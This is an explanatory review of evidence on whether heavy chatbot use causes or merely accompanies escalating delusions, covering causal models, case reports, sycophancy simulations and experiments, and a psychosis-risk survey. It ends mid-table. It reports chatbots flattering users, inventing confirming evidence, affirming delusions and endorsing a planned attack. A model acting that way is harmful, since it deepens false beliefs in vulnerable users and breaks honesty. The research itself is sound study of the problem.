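# Does heavy chatbot use drive escalating false beliefs? How the question can be measured

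## How chatbot use and false beliefs could be linked

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika reply to users in fluent, conversational language. Some people who talk to them for weeks or months come to believe that they have a divine mission, or that they and the chatbot have made a discovery that will change the world. Psychiatrists disagree about what the chatbot contributes. The conversations may cause or worsen the beliefs. People who are already becoming unwell may also turn to chatbots more than others do, or something else, such as weeks of bad sleep, may lead to both heavy chatbot use and false beliefs.

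The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the question in an August 2023 editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. According to *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025), he thought that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could set off psychosis in people prone to it, especially when the replies confirm far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases at the time, so he imagined some, including a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who has devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet.

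In 2025, the press reported cases that resembled these inventions. The New York Times described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT and received replies calling him one of the "Breakers", souls planted in a false world to wake others. Rolling Stone interviewed people whose partners believed they had brought a chatbot to life. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, around the time of a ChatGPT update that critics called too sycophantic. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or praise the user whether or not that is warranted.

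In *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but said his opinion was uninteresting until someone tested it. The cases reported in the press cannot provide that test. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* describes a study of 17 of them by researchers at King's College London and elsewhere. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), the researchers acknowledged that nobody can tell which of these people had risk factors for psychosis beforehand.

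### Delusions and ordinary mistakes

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with great conviction despite contrary evidence, and that others in their culture do not share. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) takes ten delusional themes from the manual. The grandiose theme matters most here. A grandiose belief is a false belief in one's own special powers, mission, discovery or importance.

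Many false beliefs are not delusions. Suppose a chatbot's replies have persuaded a user that a formula of theirs is new to mathematics. The user is wrong but has some reason for the belief, and drops it when a mathematician shows them a textbook that contains the formula. A user with a delusion keeps the belief, and may decide that the textbook is part of a cover-up. Psychiatrists use the term "overvalued idea" for something between the two, a preoccupation that dominates a person's life but leaves some room for doubt. Tong and colleagues think that some of the reported chatbot cases are overvalued ideas and never amounted to psychosis.

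Even specialists find the boundary hard to draw. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, note that a delusion can lack any of its classic marks (certainty, resistance to correction, impossible content), and that relying on these marks makes it hard to separate delusions from religious experience, superstition and conspiracy thinking. They also consider "false belief" a superficial description of psychosis, in which a person's whole sense of sharing a world with others changes. Their worry about chatbots is what they call existential drift, in which a user feels anchored in a shared reality because the chatbot always responds, but is retreating into a private one. This drift need not involve any delusion, so a questionnaire about beliefs could miss it.

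A yes-or-no diagnosis is too coarse for studying what heavy chatbot use does over months. Escalation is a rise over time in the conviction, preoccupation or distress attached to a false belief, or in the belief's influence on behaviour. Someone can escalate a long way without reaching a diagnosis, and someone who has had a delusion for years can escalate further. To detect escalation, a researcher needs to measure the same person at least twice.

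### Why the name "AI psychosis" is in dispute

"AI psychosis" is a press term for delusions or psychosis linked in time with chatbot use. No diagnostic manual lists it. Psychosis usually covers hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions, but Tong and colleagues note that hallucinations are uncommon in the reported cases.

Nielsen and Osler mainly object that the term "AI psychosis" is too broad. They cite a definition by Yeung and colleagues that covers the onset or worsening of any adverse psychiatric symptom after intense or prolonged chatbot use. This would include an anxious person who worries more and sleeps worse after using a chatbot but has a normal grip on reality. Grouping cases by the subject of the belief can also combine disorders that need different treatment. A conviction about a chatbot, like a conviction that the neighbours are spying, can occur in schizophrenia,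 delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease.

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025), a commentary, calls AI psychosis "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology", since people have long had delusions about the technology of their day. The psychiatrist John Torous only partly accepts the parallel. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he says he can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to them, but he can't say the same about a chatbot because it does reply.

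Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, keep the popular name as a descriptive label and make no causal claim. The alternatives also have problems. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis", but have to explain that they do not mean "induced" causally. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, use the more neutral-sounding "AI-associated delusions", but only for beliefs that user and chatbot have actively built up together. Anyone who collects cases under their definition has therefore already assumed that the chatbot contributed. A test of the causal question has to start with people selected in some other way.

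### Four causal structures

Exposure is the chatbot use whose effect a researcher is studying, described by its amount, content and timing. Dose is either how much a person uses the chatbot, measured in hours, messages or sessions (single sittings of conversation), or how strongly the chatbot shows a trait such as sycophancy.

Chatbot use may cause false beliefs (use → belief). It could do so directly, through replies that confirm and elaborate an odd idea, or indirectly, by changing the user's daily life. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) mentions that a chatbot's constant availability may disturb sleep and that its use may increase social withdrawal, both of which are risk factors for psychosis. Use could harm only people with a predisposition, meaning anything about them before the exposure that raises the chance of delusional belief. It would still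 be a cause in those people, because they would have stayed well without it.

Early illness may cause both chatbot use and false beliefs. Psychotic illnesses often begin with a prodrome, an early phase in which behaviour may change before clear symptoms appear. A person in this phase may be suspicious and awake at night, with many questions that friends do not want to discuss. According to the same review, people in a first episode of psychosis often use search engines to ask about their delusional perceptions, and they can now use a chatbot instead. Epidemiologists call it reverse causation when the outcome, or its early signs, causes the exposure.

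A third factor may cause both heavy chatbot use and false beliefs, which is called confounding. For example, someone who loses sleep after a bereavement has more time to spend with a chatbot and is also at higher risk of psychosis, even if the chatbot has no effect on their beliefs. Sleep loss is a confounder if it came before the heavy use, but if the use caused it, it is part of how use leads to false beliefs. A researcher who adjusts for sleep without knowing which came first may remove the effect they are trying to measure.

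Finally, chatbot use and false beliefs may increase each other, whichever comes first (use ⇄ belief). Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, consider such a loop likely for adolescents' mental health in general: distress draws them to chatbots, and problematic use may then reinforce harmful beliefs and displace other relationships. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. Augustin and colleagues also hypothesize such a loop, which they call an "amplification spiral".

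The four structures lead to different expectations.

| Structure | Timing | Dose | When use stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use → belief | Heavy use comes first and conviction rises afterwards | Raising or cutting a person's dose changes the later belief | Escalation slows or reverses, unless the belief now sustains itself |
| Early illness → use and belief | Suspicion, poor sleep or odd ideas appear before use climbs | More severely ill people use more, but changing the dose does not change the belief | The illness continues |
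| Third factor → use and belief | Both rise after the third factor, in either order | Heavy users have more false beliefs, but not when compared with light users who have the same third factor | Nothing changes unless the third factor also ends |
| Use ⇄ belief | Rises in use and in belief follow one another | Dose changes later belief, and belief changes later dose | The loop breaks; the belief may remain, and renewed use may revive it |

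All four explanations can produce a dose-response pattern, in which people with more exposure have more or stronger false beliefs. Finding that pattern in a survey is therefore only weak evidence for one explanation over the others. Timing is more informative but easy to misread. The early symptoms of an illness (the prodrome) may go unrecorded for months, so a person's medical file may show heavy chatbot use first and illness second even though the illness began first.

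Stopping chatbot use looks like the most direct test of its effect, but other things usually change at the same time. People often stop because they have entered hospital, where they also sleep and take medication. The same problem arises when people resume. In one published case that Augustin and colleagues list, the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but she had also stopped taking her antipsychotic drugs.

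### Four roles for the chatbot

Clinicians have approached the question by looking at individual patients. In *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, Flathers, Roux and Torous (2026) classify cases by the chatbot's role as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. Asking whether the chatbot "caused" a case means something different for each role.

A chatbot acts as a catalyst when it brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person who would not have fallen ill without it, or not at that time. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that this could certainly happen, but that it is very hard to prove and, in his judgement, very rare. He thinks it is rare because patients are not arriving at hospitals saying that AI caused their illness. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since a patient with a delusion may not see the chatbot as a cause.

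A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it worsens symptoms that a person already has. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing a diagnosed illness well and then begins a pretend romance with a chatbot, talking to it all night, every night. The patient sleeps less, sees fewer people, and relapses. The illness came before the romance, but the chatbot may well have caused the relapse. The useful comparison is within-person, between this patient's symptoms before and after the romance began.

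The chatbot is a co-author when it helps develop a harmful story that the user may then act on. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told his Replika companion about the plan, and Nielsen and Osler quote its reply that the plan was "very wise". Chail might have been just as ill without Replika, but the chatbot may have caused the content of his belief or his step from idea to action. The evidence for that is mostly in the transcripts.

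A chatbot plays the role of object when the delusion is about the chatbot. Torous imagines a person who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says the schizophrenia would probably develop even if someone took the chatbot away. In this case, the chatbot may have supplied only the theme of the delusion, as television did for earlier patients.

One chatbot can fill several of these roles for the same person, and telling a catalyst from an amplifier depends on how much is known about the person's past. Flathers and colleagues reserve "catalyst" for people who were previously healthy. Nagata and colleagues, restating the scheme, apply "amplifier" to a chatbot that reinforces prodromal symptoms. If nobody has noticed a user's prodrome, the family and the newspapers will take the chatbot for a catalyst when it is actually an amplifier. Much of the disagreement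 over whether chatbots can make healthy people delusional is about how many such users there are.

### Study types and effect measures

A cross-sectional survey measures each participant's chatbot use and beliefs at a single point in time. In a cohort study, researchers record people's chatbot use and then follow them to see who develops false beliefs. In a randomised trial, researchers assign chatbot use at random, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance.

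Researchers usually express the result as a ratio. In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 heavy users and 10 of 1,000 light users develop a delusion within a year. The risk ratio is the heavy users' risk divided by the light users' risk, or 2% / 1% = 2. The odds ratio compares the groups' odds, which are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. Here it is (20/980) / (10/990), or about 2.02. The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare but differ more when it is common. If 60% of heavy users and 40% of light users had the outcome, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 2.25.

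Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of intensive chatbot use. This doesn't mean they were twice as likely to be intensive users. It also doesn't show whether chatbot use affects risk or risk affects chatbot use. In a simple two-by-two table, the odds ratio is the same whichever variable comes first, so intensive users would also have more than twice the odds of elevated risk.

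## The case that chatbots strengthen false beliefs

People who think chatbots strengthen false beliefs argue more from how the conversations work than from surveys. They claim that a chatbot's replies leave users more convinced than they would otherwise have been, and that the increases add up over many sessions. They can accept that many of the affected users were already vulnerable.

### The feedback loop

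A folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and each strengthens it in the other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) think that a user and a chatbot can get into a similar state, although they do not suggest that the chatbot believes anything. Two of them treat patients in UK clinics and have seen this pattern in people with emerging psychosis and mania.

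The loop starts in training. Companies ask people to rate a chatbot's answers and then adjust the chatbot to produce more of what the raters liked. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so this training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

Suppose a user writes that their colleagues are plotting against them. For every reply, the software feeds the whole conversation into the language model, which produces a likely continuation. A conversation full of suspicion makes a suspicious reply more likely. The reply sounds fluent and confident whether or not it is accurate, and the user takes it as a knowledgeable outside opinion. They become more convinced and state the idea more firmly in their next message, which shapes the chatbot's next reply.

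Many chatbots can now store information about a user and add it to later conversations, along with any standing instructions the user has written. An idea the user accepted in one conversation can therefore be part of the context for the next, so ending a session does not necessarily interrupt this process. Dohnány and colleagues also suggest that the software that selects these memories could learn from users' preferences and begin to select more memories that fit the user's beliefs.

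They expect the user's attachment to the chatbot to grow in the same way. Someone who feels understood by a chatbot may talk less to friends, who would have questioned the idea. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they often form confident beliefs on little evidence, a bias psychologists call jumping to conclusions.

Interviews with affected users fit this description. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, a Stanford study, participants had often developed technical projects or sweeping theories with a chatbot, and its strong validation sometimes made it seem like an "intellectual authority". Several came to believe the chatbot was alive. However, these accounts rely on memories of a distressing time, and people may remember the chatbot's part differently once they have decided that it misled them.

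### Simulating the loop

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, played an employee whose team had not invited them to lunch. The researchers told this copy how paranoid to be at the start. A second copy played the chatbot in one of six styles, ranging from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Each conversation had ten turns, and another copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of user and chatbot, 300 in all.

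They then fitted lagged regressions, which predict each message from the one before it:

user's paranoia = 0.374 × chatbot's paranoia one message earlier + other terms

chatbot's paranoia = 0.450 × user's paranoia one message earlier + other terms

The other terms account for the speaker's own earlier paranoia, the pairing, and how far along the conversation was. If the coefficient in the first line is read as points on the rating scale, when the chatbot's previous message was one point more paranoid, the user's message was 0.374 points more paranoid. Both coefficients are positive, so each side's paranoia raised the other's.

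With real people, a bad night or an argument at work could produce the same pattern. Nothing outside the conversation can affect the simulated employee, so the simulation is decent evidence that such a loop can occur and that paranoid messages from a user make this language model's replies more paranoid.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about users. The simulated employee was the same software as the chatbot and had the same tendency to continue in the tone of the preceding text. The 0.374 figure therefore measures how suggestible GPT-4o-mini is, and a real employee might be more or less suggestible. The researchers also chose the chatbot's style, so the simulation doesn't show how often real chatbots drift into reinforcing paranoia by themselves. It lasted only ten turns, about one short session, and left out the effects of friends, sleep and stored memories between sessions. Dohnány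 and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users reveal little about human thinking. Researchers have since fitted statistical models of mutual influence to real conversations.

### The amplification spiral

Augustin and colleagues take the term "amplification spiral" from people who have experienced one. They propose that three features of chatbots combine to produce these spirals.

The first is linguistic alignment, a chatbot's tendency to copy the user's vocabulary and sentence patterns. In one press report, a man wrote in short, panicked sentences that he could no longer reach the Gemini persona he considered his partner. The chatbot's replies, usually long, became short as well. Between people, this matching builds rapport, and a chatbot can do it without agreeing with anything the user says.

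Augustin and colleagues call the second feature hyperpersonalised generation, meaning that the chatbot produces new material from the user's history and ideas. Another man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages in a receipt for Chinese food. The reply listed supposed references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. This gave him several new things to be suspicious about, whereas simple agreement would only have confirmed his existing suspicion.

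The third feature is sycophancy, which Augustin and colleagues think may matter most. They have evidence for each feature separately, but none yet that the three combine as proposed. They also state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

The spiral could work differently in different people. In someone with a psychotic illness, it would act on existing biases such as jumping to conclusions. For previously healthy users, Augustin and colleagues draw a comparison with conspiracy theories and cults, where people can drift far from reality if nobody around them disagrees. On this account, a new case does not have to involve a hidden illness, which is important for the causal view. The spiral can't explain why so few users are affected, and Augustin and colleagues say that a full account must include users' vulnerabilities.

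Researchers could test the three features separately. For example, they could have a chatbot copy the user's style while disagreeing, or switch off its memory, and see whether the user still grows more convinced.

### A model of a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only a gullible or ill person could get caught in such a loop. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who changes their beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what they assume about its source.

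The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but the user starts out undecided, at 50%. Every round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous". The more strongly they lean towards one, the more likely they are to voice it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
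3. With probability π, the chatbot responds sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

A reply pointing to "dangerous" multiplies the user's odds on that answer by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5, and a reply pointing to "safe" divides them by 1.5. After twelve more replies for "dangerous" than for "safe", the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. The user is then more than 99% sure of something false, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic delusional spiral. Sycophancy makes this more likely because a user who happens to lean towards "dangerous" says so more often and therefore gets more replies that agree.

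Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. At π = 0, almost no users became 99% sure of the falsehood. The share who did was significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached half at π = 1, where each user became certain of whichever opinion they had voiced first. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, ignoring the user's opinion, misled fewer users, so false information accounts for only part of the effect.

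They also tried two remedies. A chatbot that could report only true evidence caused fewer spirals, but it still misled some users by choosing which truths to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and who estimated how sycophantic it was as they went along, spiraled much less often. Their rate was still above the baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, but at higher values they noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the replies. Using both remedies together did not remove the effect. The informed users who still spiraled resemble Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but carried on.

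In the model, sycophancy is enough to make a careful reasoner confident of a falsehood when a chatbot is their only source of evidence. Most people have other sources. The imaginary user would also recover if given enough honest evidence, whereas a person with a delusion would not. The model therefore describes how someone could become confident in a false belief, but not how that belief could become a delusion. All its users reason alike and start from the same belief, so it cannot be used to identify who is most at risk.

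### Single-session experiments

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) reached a similar conclusion mathematically and then tested it on people. If a chatbot chooses examples to fit a user's hypothesis, the examples will fit whether or not the hypothesis is true. A user who treats them as independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

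In the experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the sequence also suggests narrower rules, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The chatbot came in five versions.

| Version | Sequences it gave | Participants who found the rule |
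|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Its own choice | 5.9% |

People using the default chatbot found the rule least often, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people using the confirming version. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions could be due to chance, but the gap between the random and default versions is too large to be due to chance. Dropouts do not explain that gap either. In the random group, 16.1% of participants left before the final confidence rating, but even if all of them had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the group would still have found it.

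*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, covers subjects that matter more to people's identity and politics than a number puzzle does, including gun control and abortion. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average in intelligence and empathy.

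Rathje and colleagues traced the rise in certainty to the one-sided facts in the chatbots' replies. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not cause the rise. This fits Chandra and colleagues' model, in which a truthful chatbot misled users only by selecting which facts to present. Participants in the Rathje study also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so many real users may resemble the model's trusting user more than its suspicious one.

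Cheng and colleagues studied how people judge their own conduct in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict in which most others thought they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or matched the majority view. Those whose reply took their side rated themselves as more in the right (regression coefficient 2.07, 95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.39). In another experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the coefficient was about half as large (1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26).

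Chatbots can also weaken beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, participants talked to a chatbot that argued against something they believed. Their certainty fell by 10 points (about 12%) if the belief was a conspiracy theory and by 5 points (about 6%) if it was another poorly supported belief. Presenting the chatbot as a human expert rather than an AI made no detectable difference. So the effect of talking to a chatbot depends on what it says, and two people who spent the same number of hours with one may have received replies that pushed their beliefs in opposite directions.

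These experiments are the best evidence so far that a chatbot's replies can change how certain an ordinary person is, because the researchers controlled which replies people saw. However, they measured ordinary opinions in people who had no reason to be losing touch with reality. A shift of a few points after one conversation might fade by the next morning. Trials lasting several weeks could test whether repeated sessions add to it.

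### Two patients with no earlier psychosis

If chatbots can cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well, we should find delusional patients who had no psychotic illness before they started using chatbots. Psychiatrists have described two such patients in detail.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate. She began using GPT-4o after an on-call period that had left her 36 hours short of sleep. At first she used it for everyday tasks, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

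She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot for information about her brother and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". It replied that it could never replace him, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it told her, "You're not crazy" and "You're at the edge of something." A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors paused the stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions had gone by the time she went home seven days later.

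The chat logs make this case more informative than most press reports. Pierre and colleagues concluded from them that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion. But the patient had lost a lot of sleep before her first conversation, was taking a stimulant, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Any of these could have contributed to the psychosis. She spent the second sleepless night talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot may have affected her partly by keeping her awake.

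She fell ill again three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She was using ChatGPT heavily again and had slept little while travelling. Her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues note that the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse therefore looks more like an effect of lost sleep, the stimulant and stopping the antipsychotic than a second effect of the chatbot.

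In August 2026, Danish psychiatrists described a patient whose case had fewer competing explanations. He was a university student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He took no medication or illegal drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. He was using ChatGPT for his master's thesis. About three months before his admission, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked it for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he began to use the chatbot much more.

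Over the next four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement as old as the universe and that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies praised these ideas, linked them to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. He wrote to politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament. His family took him to hospital, where his psychiatrists' final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

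This case lacks the stimulant, the psychiatric history and most of the sleep loss. The timing also fits the causal view, since he uploaded the diary about a month before his family first noticed a marked change in him. But no one has a history of mania before their first manic episode, and many people have their first in early adulthood. He was also under heavy strain, with both parents newly ill and another close relative dying. Uploading 200 pages of a diary might itself have been an early sign of mania, and his family recalled that he was sleeping less than usual when they first noticed the change.

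His recovery is difficult to interpret. In hospital he kept talking to ChatGPT, which kept confirming his ideas, yet he seemed to improve within days without taking the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. His improvement would be evidence that the chatbot was not sustaining the delusion, but he later said he had still been psychotic at discharge and had known what to say to be let out. He also did not raise the chatbot's role with a journalist until six months afterwards, after reading a newspaper article about similar cases. He and his psychiatrists are convinced that it contributed, although the psychiatrists acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened without it.

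In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues conclude that these delusions form or grow within the interaction with the chatbot, because hallucinations are rare and disordered thinking is uncommon. Mania could also explain the delusions, since it can produce grandiose delusions without hallucinations, and doctors considered or diagnosed a manic illness in both of these patients.

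### Predictions

The causal view and the view that early illness drives chatbot use lead to different predictions when the replies change but the user and the hours of use stay the same. For example, two equally vulnerable groups might each talk to a chatbot for ten hours a week, with one group's chatbot agreeing with far-fetched ideas and the other's questioning them. Conviction should rise faster in the first group if the feedback loop is real, but at about the same rate in both if illness drives both the use and the beliefs.

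If the loop exists, a user who voices an odd idea should show more conviction in their next message after a reply that endorses the idea than after one that challenges it, even if they were equally convinced beforehand. Switching off the chatbot's memory should also slow the rise in conviction from one session to the next. If an illness were instead running its own course, there would be no reason to expect either result.

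The two views also differ on how many people become ill. If chatbots make healthy people delusional, more people should develop delusions as chatbot use spreads. If chatbots only supply a new theme, they should replace televisions and secret agents in patients' delusions while the number of patients stays the same. Chatbots that mainly worsen existing illness could do harm without adding many new patients, and the harm would show up as longer or more severe episodes and more frequent relapses.

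## The case that people already at risk use chatbots more

Heavy chatbot users could have more delusions than light users even if chatbots don't cause them. People who are predisposed to delusions, or who already have early symptoms of psychosis, may talk to chatbots more than others do. Many people who were going to fall ill anyway would then have a history of chatbot use.

### Delusions about earlier technology

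*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces delusions of being controlled by machines from the case of James Tilly Matthews to the present. In 1810, John Haslam described Matthews, a patient who believed he was being controlled by an "air loom", a machine powered by magnetically charged gases. In 1919, Viktor Tausk wrote about patients who blamed "influencing machines" for their thoughts and movements. The imaginary machines used the most advanced technology of the day, but how they worked remained a mystery.

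Hospital records show the themes of delusions changing as new inventions spread. In Slovenian records from 1881 to 2000, delusions of outside influence and control became significantly more common after people acquired radios and televisions. American records from 1913 to 1999 show a similar rise in delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar. Reports of internet delusions began in the late 1990s. A US outpatient programme treated 228 adults with psychosis between 2016 and 2024. Of the 201 who had delusions, 104 (51.7%) mentioned new technology, such as hacked phones or coded messages on social media. The odds of such a theme rose about 15% with each later year of admission (95% confidence interval 1% to 31%).

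Psychiatrists use the term pathoplasticity when culture shapes what a delusion is about but the illness underneath stays the same. The best evidence comes from patients who had delusions about the internet but had never used it or a computer. Internet use can't have caused their illness, and they must have picked up the theme from the culture around them.

The hospital records are weaker evidence on whether a technology makes people ill, because they show only how common each theme is among existing patients. If radio had made a few extra people psychotic every year, the records would still show more delusions about radio. To rule that out, a researcher would need to know how many people in the whole population fell ill. Staff at the outpatient programme may also have asked about technology more often in later years.

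Bokhari and colleagues acknowledge that pathoplasticity can become circular, since any new theme seems to confirm it. They would like researchers to predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies. Their review also includes an Israeli report of three people with internet-related psychosis and no earlier psychiatric history. The patients were lonely or had recently suffered a loss, and had little experience with technology.

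Unlike the earlier technologies, chatbots reply to their users. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson write that "Books and films do not converse". They consider the illness familiar but concede that a technology that answers back may carry a different risk. The history therefore fits best when the chatbot is only the object of a delusion. It is less useful for understanding a user who worked out a belief over hundreds of messages, because a radio could not respond to a listener's theory and add to it.

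### Chatbot use before a diagnosis

A person in a prodrome may sleep badly, see less of their friends and begin to find ordinary events full of meaning. According to the aberrant salience hypothesis, these events seem meaningful because disturbed dopamine signalling attaches importance to things that have none. In the psychologist Daniel Freeman's model, persecutory delusions begin with the search for an explanation of such experiences.

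A chatbot would suit someone in a prodrome because it answers at any hour and the user doesn't have to worry about boring or alarming anyone. If people in this state turn to chatbots for these reasons, their use will rise for months before they see a doctor.

Search-engine records offer some support. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* reports on the Google searches that 20 people made before they were first hospitalized for psychosis. Three-quarters had looked for information about mental health, and the same proportion had typed queries that contained delusions, so people were already bringing such ideas to a computer before chatbots were common. However, the study included only patients, so it cannot show that people becoming ill search more than healthy people do.

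Comparisons with healthy volunteers suggest that people at risk search the web less. Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity*, analysed 405,523 searches by 105 patients and healthy volunteers. The patients' searches came from the year before their first psychiatric admission. The 36 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders searched more than the volunteers between midnight and 6 a.m., which fits the idea of a sleepless person looking for answers. Overall, though, the volunteers searched more than twice as much. The patients' searching did not increase as their admission approached, and their night-time searching declined.

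In *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process* (Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020), patients made an average of 193 searches in the four weeks before a first admission, while volunteers made 333 in a randomly chosen four-week period. Results before a relapse were mixed. Patients averaged 168 searches in the four weeks before a relapse admission and 97 in the four weeks after discharge, but the statistical model that the researchers chose to interpret linked relapse with less frequent searching. Search counts varied so much between patients that a few very active ones may account for the higher average before relapse. The two studies recruited mainly from the same New York hospital group over the same period, so they may share participants and should not count as two independent results.

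The researchers suggest that people developing schizophrenia search less because they lose motivation or have trouble thinking. That counts against the claim that chatbot use rises during a prodrome, although a lonely person might talk to a chatbot without searching for anything. Mania is a more plausible cause of heavier use because it brings energy, a flood of ideas and less need for sleep. The Danish student's final diagnosis was a manic episode. The search studies provide little evidence about mania, since the larger one included only five people with bipolar disorder and excluded mood disorders with psychosis.

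### A survey of 1,003 young adults

The most direct evidence that people at risk use chatbots more comes from *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026). In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They dropped 44 people who missed an attention check and 7 who answered too few questions about symptoms, leaving 952.

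Participants filled in the brief version of the Prodromal Questionnaire (PQ-B), which asks about 21 experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing each one is. Buck and Maheux placed the 267 people (28%) with a distress score of 20 or more in the elevated-risk group and the other 685 in the low-risk group. A high score means that a clinician who examined the person would be more likely to find a real risk of psychosis, but it is not a diagnosis.

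The two groups were about equally likely to have ever used generative AI. Of the 267 people at elevated risk, 241 (90%) had used it, as had 605 of the 685 at low risk (88%). Among these 846 users, the groups differed in how often they used it and what they used it for.

| Reported by users | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a chatbot several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 (1.71–3.83) |
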